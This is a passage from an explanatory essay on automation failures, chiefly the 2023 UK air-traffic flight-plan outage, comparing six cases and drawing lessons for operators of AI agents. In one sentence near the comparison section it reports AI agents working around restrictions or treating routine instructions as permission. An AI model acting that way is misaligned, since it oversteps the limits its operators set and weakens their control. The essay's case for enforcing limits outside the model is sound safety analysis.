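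The software therefore accepted DVL, and the flight appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it. Since this was impossible, the main computer disconnected itself from the controllers' system to avoid passing on bad data. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected too. Both were out of action within about 20 seconds.

The two computers were in separate rooms with separate power supplies and data feeds, which protected NATS against a fire or a broken disk. But they ran the same software, so the backup was certain to produce the same error.

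Staff working by hand could process about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with a typical 800 in a busy period. By 13:00, NATS had cut its traffic limit to 30 flights an hour. It lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose airlines cancelled their flights, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total. The panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from it, so cutting traffic was a safe but very expensive fallback.

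Recovery was slow partly because of another automatic protection. The system that delivered flight plans kept each plan until the flight-plan computer confirmed it was finished with it, so that no messages would be lost. Whenever engineers reconnected the two, the delivery system sent the same plan again and the computer shut down again. The on-call engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not ask the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for help until more than four hours into the failure. Frequentis Comsoft then found the solution in about half an hour.

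The panel thought the software should have set the troublesome flight plan aside and kept running. NATS replied that the software could not determine whether one plan was bad or many, so stopping was safest. Both arguments have merit, and a rule could combine them. The software could set aside the first plan that causes this error, alert a person, and shut down only if, say, three plans fail within ten minutes.

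NATS had asked for software that could cope with duplicate waypoint codes, but Frequentis Comsoft missed part of the logic when writing it. In June 2024, NATS also found that the original 2018 version had a different check, which would have sent this plan to a person while the software kept running. That check disappeared when the manufacturer rewrote much of the software in 2021, and NATS had not known it existed. An old version of an AI model may likewise avoid a failure for reasons nobody has written down, so an operator planning an update should run the new version on as many old inputs as possible, including ones that never caused a problem.

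NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, could provide 80% of the computer's capacity by hand. If the software failed like this every seven to nine years, the disruption would cost about as much as the staff. Correcting the software was much cheaper. The panel accepted that hiring the staff was not worthwhile, since more typing would also mean more errors, but it told NATS to look for smaller improvements.

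### Comparing what failed

Sorting the cases by type of failure shows that an agent's limits are only one of the things an operator has to get right:

| Case | What failed | What held or remained available |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | The limit, which capped each action but not the total, and the single sensor | Manual control, on the flight before the first crash |
| Überlingen | The ranking of the controller and the collision avoidance system | The advisories, which would have separated the aircraft |
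| Predator B | The handover check, then the safe state, which needed an engine | The controller's closure of the airspace |
| Hitomi | The sensor check, then the safe state, which had wrong settings | Contact with the ground, until the safe hold began |
| Voyager 2 | The check on a planned command | The scheduled reset and recovery from the ground |
| UK flight plans | The fallback, which ran the same software | Protection of controllers from bad data, and manual entry |

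A missing limit was the main problem only on the 737 MAX. If Boeing had given MCAS a cumulative limit but kept the single sensor, a false reading could still have pushed the nose down, though the pilots would have had a much better chance of correcting it. At Überlingen, no limit on either the controller or the collision avoidance system would have helped, because each gave an authorized instruction that was reasonable on its own.

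In three of the cases, the protection relied on the thing that had failed. The Predator's lost-link plan needed engine power, Hitomi's fault check used the faulty estimate, and NATS's backup had the same missing logic. In each case, the designers had prepared for a different failure. Operators can look for this weakness by listing everything each protection needs to work, then identifying any single fault that could disable both the protection and the main system.

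The safe states were also less tested than the systems they protected. Normal commands on Hitomi got daily attention, but the thruster settings went nearly four weeks before their first use. Operators should trigger safe states on purpose, in a simulator after every change and on the real vehicle when the risk is low. Voyager's reset is tested automatically because it runs several times a year.

None of these systems could look for a way around its limits, as an AI agent can. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had sometimes worked around restrictions or treated routine instructions as permission. This is a strong reason to enforce limits outside the model.

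### What case reports cannot show

The biggest gap in accident reports is the lack of information on how often the same design worked. NATS's software had processed more than 15 million flight plans before it failed on one. That failure rate is extremely low, but at British traffic levels it still means about one failure every five years. Most accident reports give even less information about successes.

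A common feature of accidents can easily look like a cause if we don't know how common it is overall. Suppose that 60% of accidents with automated aircraft involved functions that relied on a single sensor. If 60% of all such functions rely on a single sensor, the accident figures are no evidence that these are more dangerous than the rest. If only 10% do, their accident rate is 13.5 times as high as that of the rest. The physics of a faulty sensor is a good reason to want a second one, but six cases cannot show how much safer a second sensor makes the aircraft.

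A count of successes can also be misleading when the design changes. Some of NATS's 15 million plans went through the 2018 version, which had the extra check, so the total overstates the experience with the version that failed. An operator that replaces its AI model several times a year would have this problem constantly.

Investigators know the outcome, which makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. For example, JAXA counted 19 other irregularities in Hitomi's star trackers in the few weeks after launch. The Lion Air aircraft had trouble on its previous flight, and the Predator's consoles froze repeatedly. Operators also see many odd events that don't lead to accidents, and accident reports leave those out, so it is hard to say how many false alarms an operator would have had to investigate to catch these warnings.

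Operators such as airlines and satellite companies could answer part of this question by recording every time an agent reached a limit, lost a sensor or took an action that a supervisor reversed. They could then work out what share of these events came before something serious. The record would need to include uneventful cases, which staff have the least reason to write down, so software should collect it automatically.

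Investigators also depend on recorded evidence. In the Predator case, the NTSB had second-by-second data from the aircraft but only the participants' memories of some conversations, and it recommended that operators record all calls between pilots, controllers and support staff. After an accident involving an AI agent, investigators would need the exact model version, everything the agent had read, each action it proposed and the reason the gate allowed or refused it. Rerunning the same model may not produce the same plan, so without these records, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what happened.
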